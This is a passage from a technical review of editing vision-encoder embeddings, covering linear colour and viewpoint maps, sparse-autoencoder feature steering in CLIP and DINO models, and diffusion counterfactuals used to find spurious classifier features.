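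Allakhverdov and colleagues conclude that rotations in feature space control colour, but Q is a rotation only if it has an even number of eigenvalues equal to −1. An orthogonal matrix is a rotation if its determinant is 1 and includes a reflection if its determinant is −1. If k eigenvalues are −1 and the rest are 1, the determinant is (−1)ᵏ. The swap has k = 1 for a single pixel, which makes it a reflection, but k = 256 for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes it a rotation. The distinction is therefore uninformative about how an encoder represents colour. The useful finding is that some dimensions reverse while others stay the same.

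### Suppressing blue

In a second experiment, Allakhverdov and colleagues multiplied the blue channel by 0.9 and fitted an unconstrained linear map. In colour space, this multiplication has eigenvalues 1, 1 and 0.9. Repeating it n times leaves 0.9ⁿ of the blue, so repetition approaches deleting blue entirely. That limit is a projection, because deleting blue twice is the same as deleting it once, and a projection's eigenvalues are all 0 or 1.

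They reasoned that the map A in feature space should behave in the same way. If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ, then

$$A^n v = \lambda^n v$$

Aⁿ approaches a projection only if each eigenvalue λ of A either equals 1, so its powers stay at 1, or has magnitude below 1, so its powers shrink to 0. The fitted eigenvalues matched this prediction.

However, this prediction is fairly easy to satisfy. A least-squares fit produces vectors that are, on average, no longer than the ones it is fitted to. If all the patch vectors have length 1, as the reconstructor requires, the fitted map will tend to shrink vectors whatever the edit. A stricter test would be to check for a group of eigenvalues near 0.9, although an encoder might not represent brightness on the same scale as the pixels.

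Allakhverdov and colleagues also applied the map 1, 4, 8 and 12 times, and the decoded images had less blue the more times it was applied. If every application kept 90% of the blue, 28% would remain after twelve. They describe the twelvefold result as nearly identical to a photograph with its blue channel set to zero. Either the map removes blue faster than the pixel operation does, or a comparison by eye is too coarse to detect the remaining blue. Either way, the map shrinks some directions and so is not orthogonal. Their general conclusion that colour edits correspond to orthogonal maps therefore goes beyond their results.

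### Colouring grey photographs

The third experiment fitted a linear map from the embeddings of greyscale photographs to those of the colour originals. The decoded pictures had convincing colours for skin, trees, grass, sky and uniformly coloured animals.

This task differs because the grey image does not determine the original colours. A car that looks grey could have been red or blue, and a least-squares fit tends towards the average of the possible colours, so such objects will probably come out in dull or arbitrary colours. The map can work only where the content of a patch predicts its colour. For grass, it has to detect grass from the grey embedding and add whatever represents green.

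The result therefore shows that a linear map can predict the usual colours of some things from SigLIP 2's patch vectors. Linear classifiers on DINOv2 and MAE embeddings had similar success with objects in greyscale photographs. The SigLIP 2 result doesn't show that the encoder fills in the colour when it receives a grey image, since the regression learned the link between grass and green from colour photographs. The reconstructor also learned from ordinary colour photographs and might contribute some of the green. Decoding the grey embeddings without the map would show how much it contributes.

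### How strong the colour evidence is

Allakhverdov and colleagues trained the reconstructor without any swapped images. They fitted the maps without the reconstructor, using different photographs from those it was trained on. The reconstructor therefore had no chance to learn the expected result. Its reconstructions of pixel-swapped photographs also show that it can handle unnatural colours.

But the evidence is mostly visual. A more direct test would be to measure the distance between Qf and f* on new images, without a decoder, and compare it with the distance between f and f*. Lenc and Vedaldi included this comparison with an unchanged embedding in their HOG experiments. A global colour change is also an easy case for a matrix that treats every patch alike, because every pixel changes by the same rule.

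In *How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?*, Krey, Neukirch and Strodthoff (2026) tested a much wider range of edits. They used two encoders trained with labels, ConvNeXt and SwinV2, and the self-supervised DINOv3. They changed colours, rotated images, covered parts of images with coloured rectangles, and had an image-editing model switch on a car's headlights or put a teddy bear on a bed. For each edit, they fitted one linear map shared by all positions and compared it with non-linear alternatives, including a transformer that received the whole grid. A diffusion decoder called FeatInv then produced the images.

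For the two supervised encoders, the linear map often did almost as well as the transformer, while adding a single learned vector did clearly worse. DINOv3's results were less consistent. They were markedly worse at one of the three layers tested, and some pictures became darker or changed colour where they shouldn't have. Greyscale conversion and hue shifts worked reliably for most combinations of encoder and map. Rectangles and new objects were hardest. A shared map receives one patch vector at a time, so it can add a teddy bear to the middle of a bed only if the vector indicates that the patch is there.

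Krey and colleagues also measured the change in the embedding directly, using ConvNeXt's last layer. For rotations and greyscale conversion, the average cosine between the predicted and actual changes was about 0.82 to 0.87. For horizontal mirroring, the two changes were nearly at right angles, yet the decoded pictures showed correctly mirrored cars. Krey and colleagues had rearranged the patch vectors into mirrored order before applying the map, and for this edit the rearrangement alone was enough to produce a good picture, so the result was not evidence for the fitted matrix.

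Applying a map repeatedly exposes its small errors. Krey and colleagues fitted a map for a 10° shift in hue and applied it 36 times, which should bring every colour back to its starting point. The repeated edit broke down before completing the circle, after a number of steps that depended on the starting image. They attribute this to accumulated errors and hues missing from the training images. A perfect map would have eigenvalues of magnitude 1. Over 36 steps, an eigenvalue of magnitude 0.97 shrinks the corresponding component of the embedding to 0.33 times its original size, and one of magnitude 1.03 increases it to 2.9 times. A map can thus be accurate enough for one edit without reproducing the structure of the colour circle. Krey and colleagues claim only that linear maps often suffice to predict edits, not that the embedding spaces are linear.

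### Changes of viewpoint

Colour changes may be unusually easy for linear maps to reproduce. *SeeSE3* (2026) tested whether frozen encoders respond linearly to camera motion in indoor scenes, and they generally did not. DINOv2 had an R² of about −0.28, which is worse than always predicting the average. The embeddings became linearly equivariant after a small non-linear network transformed them. The original embeddings therefore contained information about camera motion, but a single matrix could not reproduce the effect of that motion on them.

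Lyu, Liu and Yan (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning*, argue that this difficulty is built into vision transformers. The order of 3D rotations matters, and combining a long sequence of them is believed to need more sequential steps than a transformer of fixed depth can perform. In their experiments, vision transformers handled shifts, whose order doesn't matter, better than long sequences of 3D rotations. The theoretical argument seems weak, though, because the encoder receives only a picture of the final pose, in which the rotations have already been combined. The experimental results are still evidence against a simple linear map for 3D rotation, but they don't prove that such encoders can't have one.

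### Training an encoder to be equivariant

Equivariance can also be a training objective. Garrido, Najman and LeCun (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Split Invariant Equivariant Representations*, divided a 512-number embedding into two halves. During training, the first half had to stay the same when a rendered 3D object rotated, while the second had to change by a matrix computed from the rotation g:

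$$z'_{\text{equi}} \approx M(g)\, z_{\text{equi}}$$

Training applied this loss to the outputs of projectors placed on top of each half. Earlier methods gave a linear layer g as an extra input. The layer could leave the embedding unchanged whatever the value of g, and in practice it did, so the encoders became roughly invariant. Garrido and colleagues instead generated M(g) from g using a second network with no constant term, so that the matrix had to depend on the rotation.

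A small network could predict the rotation between two views from the resulting embeddings with an R² of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for VICReg, the invariant method this one was based on. Classification accuracy fell slightly, from 84.7% to 82.9%. When Garrido and colleagues applied the matrix for a requested rotation, the nearest of 50 views of the object was the correct one 30% of the time. This is well above the 2% expected by chance, but the matrix is still far from exact. The split is also incomplete, since a classifier using the half meant for rotation still reached 80.3% accuracy on objects.

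*Structuring Representation Geometry with Rotationally Equivariant Contrastive Learning* (2023) trains an encoder so that distorting an image in a given way multiplies its embedding by an orthogonal matrix that is the same for every image. Allakhverdov and colleagues looked for this property in an already trained SigLIP 2.

Image world models don't require the map to be linear. In *Learning and Leveraging World Models in Visual Representation Learning*, Garrido, Assran and colleagues (2024) extended I-JEPA by giving its predictor information about which colour changes, blurring or greyscale conversion separated two versions of an image. From one version, the predictor, a transformer with up to 18 layers, output the embedding of the other. They ranked 256 altered images by their distance from the prediction and averaged the reciprocal of the correct image's rank, so a perfect predictor scores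 1. The score was 0.79 in their default setting and 0.00 when the predictor wasn't given the changes. The predictor was less accurate at undoing greyscale conversion, because the colour information was gone.

Here too, the equivariant embeddings were less useful for classification. A linear classifier on ImageNet reached 67.5% accuracy with them and 74.5% with embeddings from a version that a shallower predictor had made nearly invariant. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) tries to avoid this conflict between equivariance and accuracy by encouraging equivariance in intermediate layers instead of the final embedding.

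Both Garrido studies checked their predictions by retrieving the nearest existing image, not by decoding. Retrieval avoids details that a decoder might invent, but the match can only be as close as the image collection allows. The results are also weak evidence about ordinary DINO or MAE, because these encoders were trained to have the property that the studies tested.

### A plane for viewing direction

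Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, looked for a simple geometric structure in models that had no such objective. Each rendered scene contained a red and a blue sphere. As the camera moved around them, the renderer kept their centres at the same two pixels, so a model couldn't infer the viewing direction α from their positions. Ding took the difference between the features at the two spheres, subtracted its average along the camera's path, and fitted

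$$\tilde h(\alpha) \approx W \begin{pmatrix} \cos\alpha \\ \sin\alpha \end{pmatrix}$$

with the same matrix W for all scenes. The two columns of W define a plane, and turning the camera by an angle δ should rotate the features by δ within it. On new scenes, this plane explained 69% of the variation in DINOv2, 53% in MAE, 54% in CLIP and 41% in SigLIP. It also appeared in four diffusion models, including PixArt-α, where it explained 71%.

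Ding tested edits only in PixArt-α, a text-to-image generator, so the edits changed the generator's own features rather than an embedding from a separate encoder. A linear readout from the next layer normally recovered the direction to within 7°. Removing the variation in the plane raised the error to 37°, while removing a comparable amount of variation elsewhere raised it only to 9°. Later layers evidently get much of their information about direction through the plane.

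However, rotating the features by 180° within the plane did not reverse the direction. At the next layer, the readout was about 90° from both the old and requested directions, and later layers largely returned to the old direction. Ding then held the plane at a new direction while PixArt-α regenerated eight images that DDIM inversion could reproduce faithfully. The edit changed the spheres' material, the shadows and the ground texture, but the viewpoint moved by at most 7° instead of the requested 90° or 180°. Ding's explanation is that the viewpoint also depends on the floor, shadows and background, which the edit to the spheres' features didn't reach.

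These results don't show what would happen if someone rotated the plane in DINOv2's features and decoded them. The plane also depends on the kind of scene. When Ding replaced the spheres with scanned household objects, all eight models had a separate plane for each pair of objects rather than one shared by all scenes. A rotation fitted on the spheres would therefore probably fail on those objects, even if it turned the camera correctly around the spheres.

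## Editing one learned feature at a time with sparse autoencoders

Most of the edits so far began with a change someone chose in advance, such as wetter streets, swapped colours or a new camera angle. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of directions from the embeddings, without labels or captions. An analyst then changes an embedding along one direction at a time to see how each affects the decoded image. The method should suit DINO and MAE well because they have no text encoder to supply directions, but researchers have mostly tried it on CLIP.

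### More features than dimensions

In an orthogonal basis, every feature has a direction at right angles to all the others, so editing one doesn't change the score of any other. But a space of d dimensions has room for only d such directions. To see why, take unit vectors v₁, …, vₙ at right angles to each other and suppose that some combination of them is zero:

$$c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + \dots + c_n v_n = 0$$

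If nonzero orthogonal vectors satisfy c_1v_1 + ... + c_nv_n = 0, taking the dot product of both sides with any v_j gives c_j = 0, so the vectors are linearly independent. A d-dimensional space can contain at most d linearly independent vectors. An embedding of 1,280 numbers can therefore give at most 1,280 features their own orthogonal directions, but photographs surely differ in more ways than that.

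An encoder can represent more features if their directions overlap a little, an arrangement researchers call superposition. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the number of directions that fit then grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even random directions are nearly orthogonal in 768 dimensions, where the cosine between two of them is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036.

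The overlap causes interference: if m features are active with strength 1 in d dimensions, an inactive feature gets a false score of typical size √(m/d). In 768 dimensions, this is 0.10 for 8 active features, which is easy to ignore, but 1 for 768 active features, which is as large as a real signal. Superposition therefore works only if few of the available features are active in each image.

A sparse autoencoder relies on this. It rewrites an embedding z as a list of coefficients a, one for each atom in its dictionary, and rebuilds the embedding from them:

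$$a = \sigma\big(E(z - b)\big), \qquad \hat z = Da + b$$

E and D are learned matrices, b is a learned offset, and σ sets negative values to zero. The columns of D are the atoms d₁, d₂ and so on. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|z - \hat z\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a\|_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the total size of the coefficients. There are more atoms than dimensions, so many combinations of atoms would give the same embedding. The second term favours combinations that use few atoms. Newer versions drop this penalty and keep only the k largest coefficients.

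Many atoms may never be active for any image. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) describes a remedy that adds an extra loss to train some of these dead atoms to reconstruct the error z − ẑ.

The loss measures reconstruction and sparsity, not meaning, so two properties that always occur together can share an atom. The dictionary also depends on the training run. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 4,096 atoms from different random starting points and matched their atoms as closely as possible. The average cosine similarity between matched atoms was only 0.16, but it was 0.92 for the 512 most heavily used atoms, which accounted for 99% of the total coefficient weight. An edit with a rare atom therefore supports a claim about the encoder only after it has been repeated with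 a second dictionary. Fel and colleagues address this variation between training runs by requiring every atom to be a weighted average of real embeddings.

### Changing one coefficient

To edit an image, the analyst replaces one coefficient a_k with a new value a′_k. Rebuilding the embedding from the edited coefficients gives Da′ + b, but this vector lacks whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The picture would change even if the analyst had left every coefficient alone. Adding the missing part back solves this:

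$$z' = Da' + b + (z - \hat z) = z + (a'_k - a_k)\,d_k$$

The other atoms cancel, leaving the familiar edit z + αv, where the direction v is an atom. The autoencoder supplies this atom and measures how active it was in the original image, which gives a natural scale for the step.

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the coefficient by a factor γ, which changes the embedding by (γ − 1)a_k d_k. Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 2 doubles it. If the feature was absent, multiplying has no effect, so the analyst has to set its coefficient directly. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) computes the change the same way for CLIP embeddings but multiplies all the active coefficients at once. The change is (γ − 1)(ẑ − b), which moves the embedding further from the offset b and exaggerates whatever makes the image distinctive.

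The part that needs adding back can be large. If an autoencoder explains 88% of the variance in the embeddings, the missing part has a typical length of √0.12, or about 35%, of an embedding's typical distance from the mean. If the decoder still draws a dog after a "dog" coefficient is set to zero, information about the dog may remain in the missing part or in other atoms with similar meanings, so the failed edit doesn't show that the atom is unrelated to dogs.

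### Pushing CLIP features to 7.5 times their maximum

*Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (Daujotas, 2024) was an early demonstration with decoded pictures. The encoder was a large CLIP model that outputs 1,280 numbers per image, and the decoder was Kandinsky 2.2, an existing diffusion model that generates pictures from CLIP embeddings. Daujotas computed embeddings for 1.4 million ImageNet photographs and trained an autoencoder on them with 163,840 atoms, 128 for each dimension. About 58,000 atoms were active for at least one image, and the rest were dead. The autoencoder explained 88% of the variance. Pictures decoded without the unexplained part lost some of their aesthetic quality, so Daujotas added it back during edits.

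Some atoms corresponded to dog breeds or times of day, and others to image borders or the presence of two of something. To show what each atom does, Daujotas added it to the embedding of a standard template picture and decoded the result. One atom produced a picture of the template's subject being held, and another turned the subject into an American robin. A human rater judged that 88% of 200 randomly sampled pictures clearly showed the intended edit. The pictures that stayed close to the template mostly came from atoms for features such as text and fine compression artefacts.

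For these pictures, Daujotas set each feature to 7.5 times its maximum activation across the photographs in the collection. Suppose the template's embedding has length 1 and an atom at right angles to it contributes at most 0.3 to any real embedding. At that maximum, the edited embedding has a cosine of 0.96 with the template. At 7.5 times the maximum, the cosine with the template falls to 0.41 and the cosine with the atom rises to 0.91, so the decoder draws mostly the atom, with a little of the template.

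This is a reasonable way to find out what an atom represents. Daujotas trained the autoencoder without using Kandinsky, so if an atom is active for photographs of robins and Kandinsky also generates a robin from it, the agreement is evidence of what the direction represents. It is much weaker evidence of how much of the feature real images contain, because an atom might change nothing visible at ordinary strengths and still produce a clear robin at 7.5 times the maximum. The edited embedding is also probably outside the data support, where Kandinsky may produce the most similar thing it learned to generate.

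Daujotas reports that strong edits caused no noticeable loss of quality, and that users could move a subject from one photograph to another or stack hundreds of edits. But a reader who tried the public tool found that edits tended to push the model rapidly out of distribution and break its abilities. Neither observation is conclusive, and a more informative test would be to decode each atom at several strengths up to its observed maximum and compare the results with random directions of the same length.

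The 88% of variance explained is also hard to judge, since Daujotas doesn't report how many atoms a typical image uses. An autoencoder that could use any number of atoms per image could reconstruct embeddings almost perfectly even if the atoms were meaningless.

### Clear labels and effective edits

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 65,536 atoms on layer 22 of a CLIP encoder, then scored every atom on two properties. To score interpretability, they recorded how active each atom was on a set of images and compared this pattern with how well a CLIP model matched the same images to each of 1,197 concept names. The best-matching name became the atom's label, and the closeness of the match became its interpretability score.

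Kulkarni and colleagues measured steerability mainly through the answers of LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images. They took the CLIP features of a blank white image, set one atom to a high value at every position, and asked LLaVA to say in one word what the image showed. They then compared that word with the atom's label. They repeated the test with a version of LLaVA that uses DINOv2.

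As a further test, they trained an autoencoder for the CLIP encoder used by a version of unCLIP based on Stable Diffusion 2.1, and used unCLIP to decode the edited embeddings into pictures. Here they measured steerability as the average DINOv2 similarity between the decoded picture and the 16 photographs that most activated the atom. The table shows how many atoms scored above average on each property.

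| Interpretability | Steerability | CLIP, LLaVA's words | DINOv2, LLaVA's words | CLIP, unCLIP's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Above average | 18.8% | 19.8% | 11.9% |
| Above average | Below average | 19.9% | 23.4% | 14.5% |
| Below average | Above average | 25.0% | 23.8% | 42.8% |
| Below average | Below average | 36.3% | 33.1% | 30.8% |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that most atoms are of little use for explanation or control. However, the 18.8% figure depends heavily on the cut-offs. It rose to 29.1% when they replaced the average steerability with the score of CLIP's own neurons.

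Interpretability and steerability scores are unrelated, so a clear label is almost no guide to whether an edit will work. In the first test, 38.7% of atoms were above average in interpretability and 43.9% in steerability, so about 17% would be above average in both by chance. The actual figure is barely higher. For unCLIP, chance would give 14.4%, and the actual figure is lower. The scores may be unrelated partly because the LLaVA test depends on the label. An atom with the wrong label will score badly even if it always has the same effect.

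The unCLIP pictures were often noisy. This may be partly because Kulkarni and colleagues decoded the autoencoder's reconstruction without adding back the part it missed, and set atoms to a fixed value of 50 regardless of their usual range. They also developed a version that removes the lowest-scoring atoms and adds new ones trained to represent named concepts. Its pictures were cleaner, although the average similarity score rose only from 0.642 to 0.659. A CLIP classifier supplied the targets for the new concepts, so these edits are weaker evidence of how the encoder organises images by itself.

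For 1,329 of these named concepts, the correlation between steerability in LLaVA and in unCLIP was only 0.06, so an atom that changes LLaVA's answer may not change a picture. The two systems use different CLIP encoders and layers, so this doesn't prove that the same atom would behave differently in each.

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), Joseph, Suresh and colleagues also measured effects in words. They changed atoms while CLIP was processing an image and recorded how its probabilities shifted over a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. In the layer they examined most closely, 1,322 of 12,000 atoms passed their threshold for steerability. Because they intervened inside the encoder, their results show that CLIP's output depends on those atoms, which editing the final embedding can't show. They didn't decode any images, so the atoms' visual effects are unknown.

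A dictionary can also have no atom for the property an analyst wants to edit. Although Kulkarni and colleagues trained their CLIP autoencoder on ImageNet, it had no matching atom for 27% of the concepts in one list related to ImageNet and 45% in another. CLIP might still represent the missing concepts along directions that a linear probe could find.

### DINO encoders

Many more studies of the DINO family examine dictionaries than decode edits. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained autoencoders on DINOv2's class tokens. Some atoms were active for every ImageNet class in a broader group, such as whales or woodwind instruments. Across all layers, 479 atoms covered more than 99% of such a group, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions. The paper's edited images come from a separate experiment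 that changed Stable Diffusion's text encoder, so they are not evidence about DINOv2.

| Study | Encoder | Main test | Decoded edited embeddings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daujotas | CLIP | Human ratings of edited pictures | Yes, with Kandinsky 2.2 |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | CLIP | LLaVA's words and unCLIP's pictures | Yes, with unCLIP |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | DINOv2 | LLaVA's words | No |
| Joseph and colleagues | CLIP | CLIP's probabilities for words | No |
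| Papadimitriou and colleagues | CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2, AIMv2 | Stability and geometry of the dictionary | No |
| Ro and colleagues | CLIP | Accuracy after removing groups of atoms | No |
| Olson and colleagues | DINOv2 | Classification and concept hierarchy | No |
| Fel and colleagues | DINOv2 | Geometry and use of atoms in other tasks | Not in the main experiments |
| Gu and colleagues | DINOv3, SigLIP 2 | Re-encoding, and predicting activations from edited pictures | Yes, with RAEv2 |

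Gu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for a self-supervised encoder. They trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 atoms on the patch vectors of DINOv3's second-to-last layer. To edit an image, they changed one atom's coefficient in the patches that held most of its activation, ran the encoder's last layer, and decoded the result with RAEv2. One atom was active on birds with pale tail feathers, but the photographs alone didn't show whether it represented the tail's colour, the tail's pose or the bird's flight. Increasing its coefficient turned the tail feathers white, which suggests that the atom represents colour.

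To test whether such pictures help in general, they asked the language model GPT-5.6 Terra to predict which of two similar photographs would activate an atom more. The model first received example photographs with high and low activation, then the same examples plus edited pictures. Across four datasets and two encoders, the edited pictures improved accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in seven of the eight combinations and reduced it by 0.7 points in the other. For DINOv3 on bird photographs, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 74.8%. The edited pictures therefore add some information, but ordinary photographs that lack the feature helped considerably more.

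Gu and colleagues also passed the edited pictures back through the encoder and the autoencoder. For single patch atoms, the feature moved in the requested direction only 64.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for random changes. The failures may come from the atom or from the decoder, but in either case a single edited picture is weak evidence of what an atom means.

Features of the class token did better, at 87.0%, though these edits involved many atoms at once. RAEv2 accepts only patch vectors, so Gu and colleagues had to change the class token's feature y indirectly. They computed how much y would respond to each patch atom:

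$$q_{p,k} = \nabla_{h_p} y \cdot d_k$$

where h_p is the vector of patch p. They then selected atoms that were both active in the image and influential, and combined them with these values as weights. Following the plain gradient instead, without any atoms, was far less reliable. At one strength, the plain gradient raised the feature by 342.5 inside the encoder, but after decoding and re-encoding it had fallen by 18.5. With 256 atoms and a starting change of the same size, the feature rose by 99.8 inside the encoder and was still 33.9 higher after re-encoding. An edit can evidently have a huge effect on the embedding that the decoded picture doesn't preserve.

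The most influential atom in several of these edits was what Fel and colleagues call an "Elsewhere" concept. They found that such atoms in DINOv2 are active on almost every patch except those showing a particular object, and become inactive if the object is removed from the image. When Gu and colleagues edited only their Elsewhere atom, nearly the whole image changed. An atom therefore does not always describe the patches where it is active. Ro and colleagues found a related problem in CLIP. When the crop was shifted by a single patch, some atoms stayed active on the same content, but others moved unpredictably. The atoms that moved unpredictably carried information about the whole image, so changing one of them in a single patch is not really a local edit.

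### Prototypes instead of directions

Fel and colleagues began with a dictionary of 32,000 atoms for DINOv2, which used 8 atoms per token and explained more than 88% of the variance. The atoms overlapped more than random vectors do, whereas superposition would favour nearly orthogonal directions. Some atoms formed opposite pairs, such as one for white shirts and another for black ones.

Fel and colleagues therefore propose that a token is a sum of several mixtures of prototypes. One mixture might place it near "rabbit" among animals, another near "brown" among colours and a third near "fluffy" among textures. In symbols,

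$$z = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_j \lambda_{ij}\, p_{ij}, \qquad \lambda_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \lambda_{ij} = 1$$

where S is the small set of groups that the token uses, p_ij is prototype j in group i, and λ_ij is its weight. They call this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, after the mathematical name for adding sets in this way.

The hypothesis comes partly from how transformers work. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights, and the layer adds up the heads' outputs. This does not establish the hypothesis, because it requires prototypes that many images share, and the vectors that a head averages are different for every image. A transformer also has other layers that don't compute averages.

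If the hypothesis is right, an edit along a straight line should work only up to a limit. Suppose a rabbit's colour is 60% brown and 40% white. Adding α(p_white − p_brown) makes it whiter until α reaches 0.6, when the rabbit is entirely white. A larger α would make the brown weight negative, which isn't possible under the hypothesis, so the embedding would leave the data support. For a rabbit that is already 90% white, the limit is 0.1. Adding the white prototype without removing any brown generally takes the embedding outside the data support immediately, because the colour weights then add up to more than 1.

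The same geometry predicts that a steady push in one direction first approaches a prototype and then moves away from it. Along a direction v of length 1, the embedding is closest to prototype p at

$$\alpha^* = v \cdot (p - z)$$

and beyond that the effect should weaken. A linear probe applied to the edited embedding would never reveal this, since its score along v rises by α however far the edit goes. Fel and colleagues suggest moving towards the prototype itself and stopping there.

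If two image tokens use the same groups, every point on the straight line between them is another valid mixture, so interpolation should stay within the data support. But tokens from a rabbit and a brick wall might use different groups. Their midpoint would then mix an animal group with a building-material group, each with weights that add up to only 0.5, and would generally fall outside the data support.

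Fel and colleagues found that straight lines between DINOv2 tokens quickly moved away from real embeddings, while paths through chains of neighbouring tokens stayed close, which they count in favour of their proposal. But the paths were almost certain to stay close because they pass through real tokens, and straight lines would move away from the data if its support were curved in any way. They also found that ten prototypes per image could reconstruct its tokens more accurately than their autoencoder, but they chose those prototypes separately for each image, while the autoencoder had to use one dictionary for all of them. They describe the evidence as preliminary, and prove that even a perfect set of embeddings from one layer would generally not determine the prototypes uniquely.

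Decoded edits could test the proposal more directly. Gu and colleagues found that strong positive edits in DINOv3 increasingly changed features other than the target, and that the effect of the plain gradient eventually reversed. The prototype geometry predicts this reversal, but a decoder that fails on unfamiliar embeddings would also cause one. An analyst could calculate α* for many images before decoding, then measure where the effect peaks in the re-encoded pictures. If the peak followed α* across images with two separately trained decoders, decoder failure would be a much less likely explanation.

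## Edits that test which features a classifier uses

A classifier can give the right label for the wrong reason. If most training photographs of fireboats include a jet of water, the classifier may learn to detect the jet and then label a fountain as a fireboat. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) call such a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to trigger the label in a picture with no object of that class. They found 322 spurious features in 233 ImageNet classes and checked examples on real photographs. Four classifiers labelled bird feeders without birds as hummingbirds, and graffiti without freight cars as freight cars.

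This check needs photographs that show the feature without the object, which can be hard to find. With an editing method, a researcher can instead change the suspected feature in any photograph and check whether the label changes. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for such an edited image, called a counterfactual: the label changes, the picture stays close to the original, and the result looks plausible. An adversarial example, which alters pixels by amounts too small to see, can meet the first two conditions without showing which feature mattered.

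Many methods use the classifier's gradients to search for the counterfactual. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduced DiME, which uses these gradients to steer a diffusion model. Ordinary classifiers work poorly on noisy images, so DiME has to estimate a clean image at every step. According to Oueslati and colleagues, this takes about 1,800 diffusion steps per counterfactual.

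Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders (DiDAE) edit an embedding instead, and need no gradients. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, presented a first version in January 2026, and Bender and colleagues extended it in October. They applied it to seven tasks:

| Task | Possible shortcut | Encoder whose embedding they edited | Dictionary of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
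| Square: brightness of a small square | Background brightness | ResNet-18 trained on labels | Procrustes or SVD |
| CelebA: blond hair | Sex | CLIP | Procrustes |
| Camelyon17: tumour in tissue | Hospital | PLIP, an image-text encoder for pathology | Sparse, 1,024 atoms |
| Sparse Numbers: whether 128 appears | The number 713 | ResNet-18 trained on labels | Sparse, 1,000 atoms |
| NICO++: crocodile or lizard | Surroundings | CLIP | Sparse, 6,144 atoms |
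| ImageNet: freight or passenger car | Not known in advance | CLIP | Sparse, 6,144 atoms |
| ImageNet: fireboat or lifeboat | Water jet | CLIP | Sparse, 6,144 atoms |

None of these encoders is strictly self-supervised. DINOv3 appears only in the two ImageNet tasks, where the edits change CLIP embeddings, but the classifier being tested is a linear probe on DINOv3 embeddings. The results can show which images change a DINOv3-based decision, but they provide little evidence about directions in DINOv3's own embedding space.

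### From a photograph to a verified flip

The classifier may not use the encoder's embeddings at all, so Bender and colleagues first fit a linear stand-in for it:

$$P(z) = w \cdot z + b$$

P is positive for one class and negative for the other. For each photograph and each atom v_k, the procedure for finding the features a classifier uses is then:

1. Encode the photograph to get z, and recover the noise from which the decoder reproduces it.
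2. Read the atom's coefficient c_k.
3. Replace c_k with the lowest or highest value that the atom takes on a validation set, whichever moves P towards the other class. The embedding becomes z′ = z + (c′_k − c_k)v_k.
4. Stop if P(z′) still has its original sign. Otherwise, count a flip in embedding space.
5. Decode z′ with the recovered noise and give the picture to the real classifier. If its label changes, count a flip in the decoded image.
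6. Encode the picture again. If c_k has moved in the requested direction, count a verified flip.

The limits in step 3 replaced two fixed rules from January. One changed c_k to −c_k, whatever the atom's usual range. The other moved the embedding along v_k until the stand-in's score went from P(z) to −P(z), which takes a step of −2P(z)/(w · v_k). This step can be very large when v_k is almost at right angles to w. For example, with a score of 1.2 and w · v_k = 0.02, the step is −120, and no real image is likely to have the resulting embedding.

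Limits taken from data prevent this, but they apply to one coefficient at a time. A value typical of bright sunlight and a value typical of a starry sky can each be within range, although no photograph combines them. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that nothing constrains the edited embedding as a whole. Each edit also goes to the limit, which may come from a single unusual validation image. A flip therefore shows that an extreme value of the feature changes the label, though a much smaller change might have been enough.

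### Which edits cross the boundary

A step of size δ along v_k changes the stand-in's score by δ(w · v_k). To reach the boundary, the step has to be

$$\delta_k^{*} = -\frac{P(z)}{w \cdot v_k}$$

Suppose a photograph has a score of 1.2 and the limits allow a step of −2.0 along either of two atoms:

| Alignment with the probe, w · v_k | Step needed | Step allowed | Score after the edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
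| 0.5 | −2.4 | −2.0 | 0.2 | Same class |
| 0.8 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −0.4 | Crosses the boundary |

The atom with alignment 0.5 does not flip the decision here, but it lowers the score by 1.0, so it would flip the decision for a photograph that started at 0.9. The number of flips therefore depends on how confident the classifier is and how widely the atom varies, as well as how strongly the classifier responds to it. An atom that causes no flips may still influence many decisions.

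If one coefficient can't be changed enough to flip the classifier's prediction, changing two at once may flip it. On NICO++, Bender and colleagues lowered one atom's coefficient and raised another's in the same edit, for example to replace the rocks behind a lizard with grass. These paired edits flip more predictions, but we can't tell from a flip which of the two atoms was responsible.

### Where the directions come from

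With labels, DiDAE uses orthogonal Procrustes, which fits one direction for each labelled property and keeps the directions at right angles.

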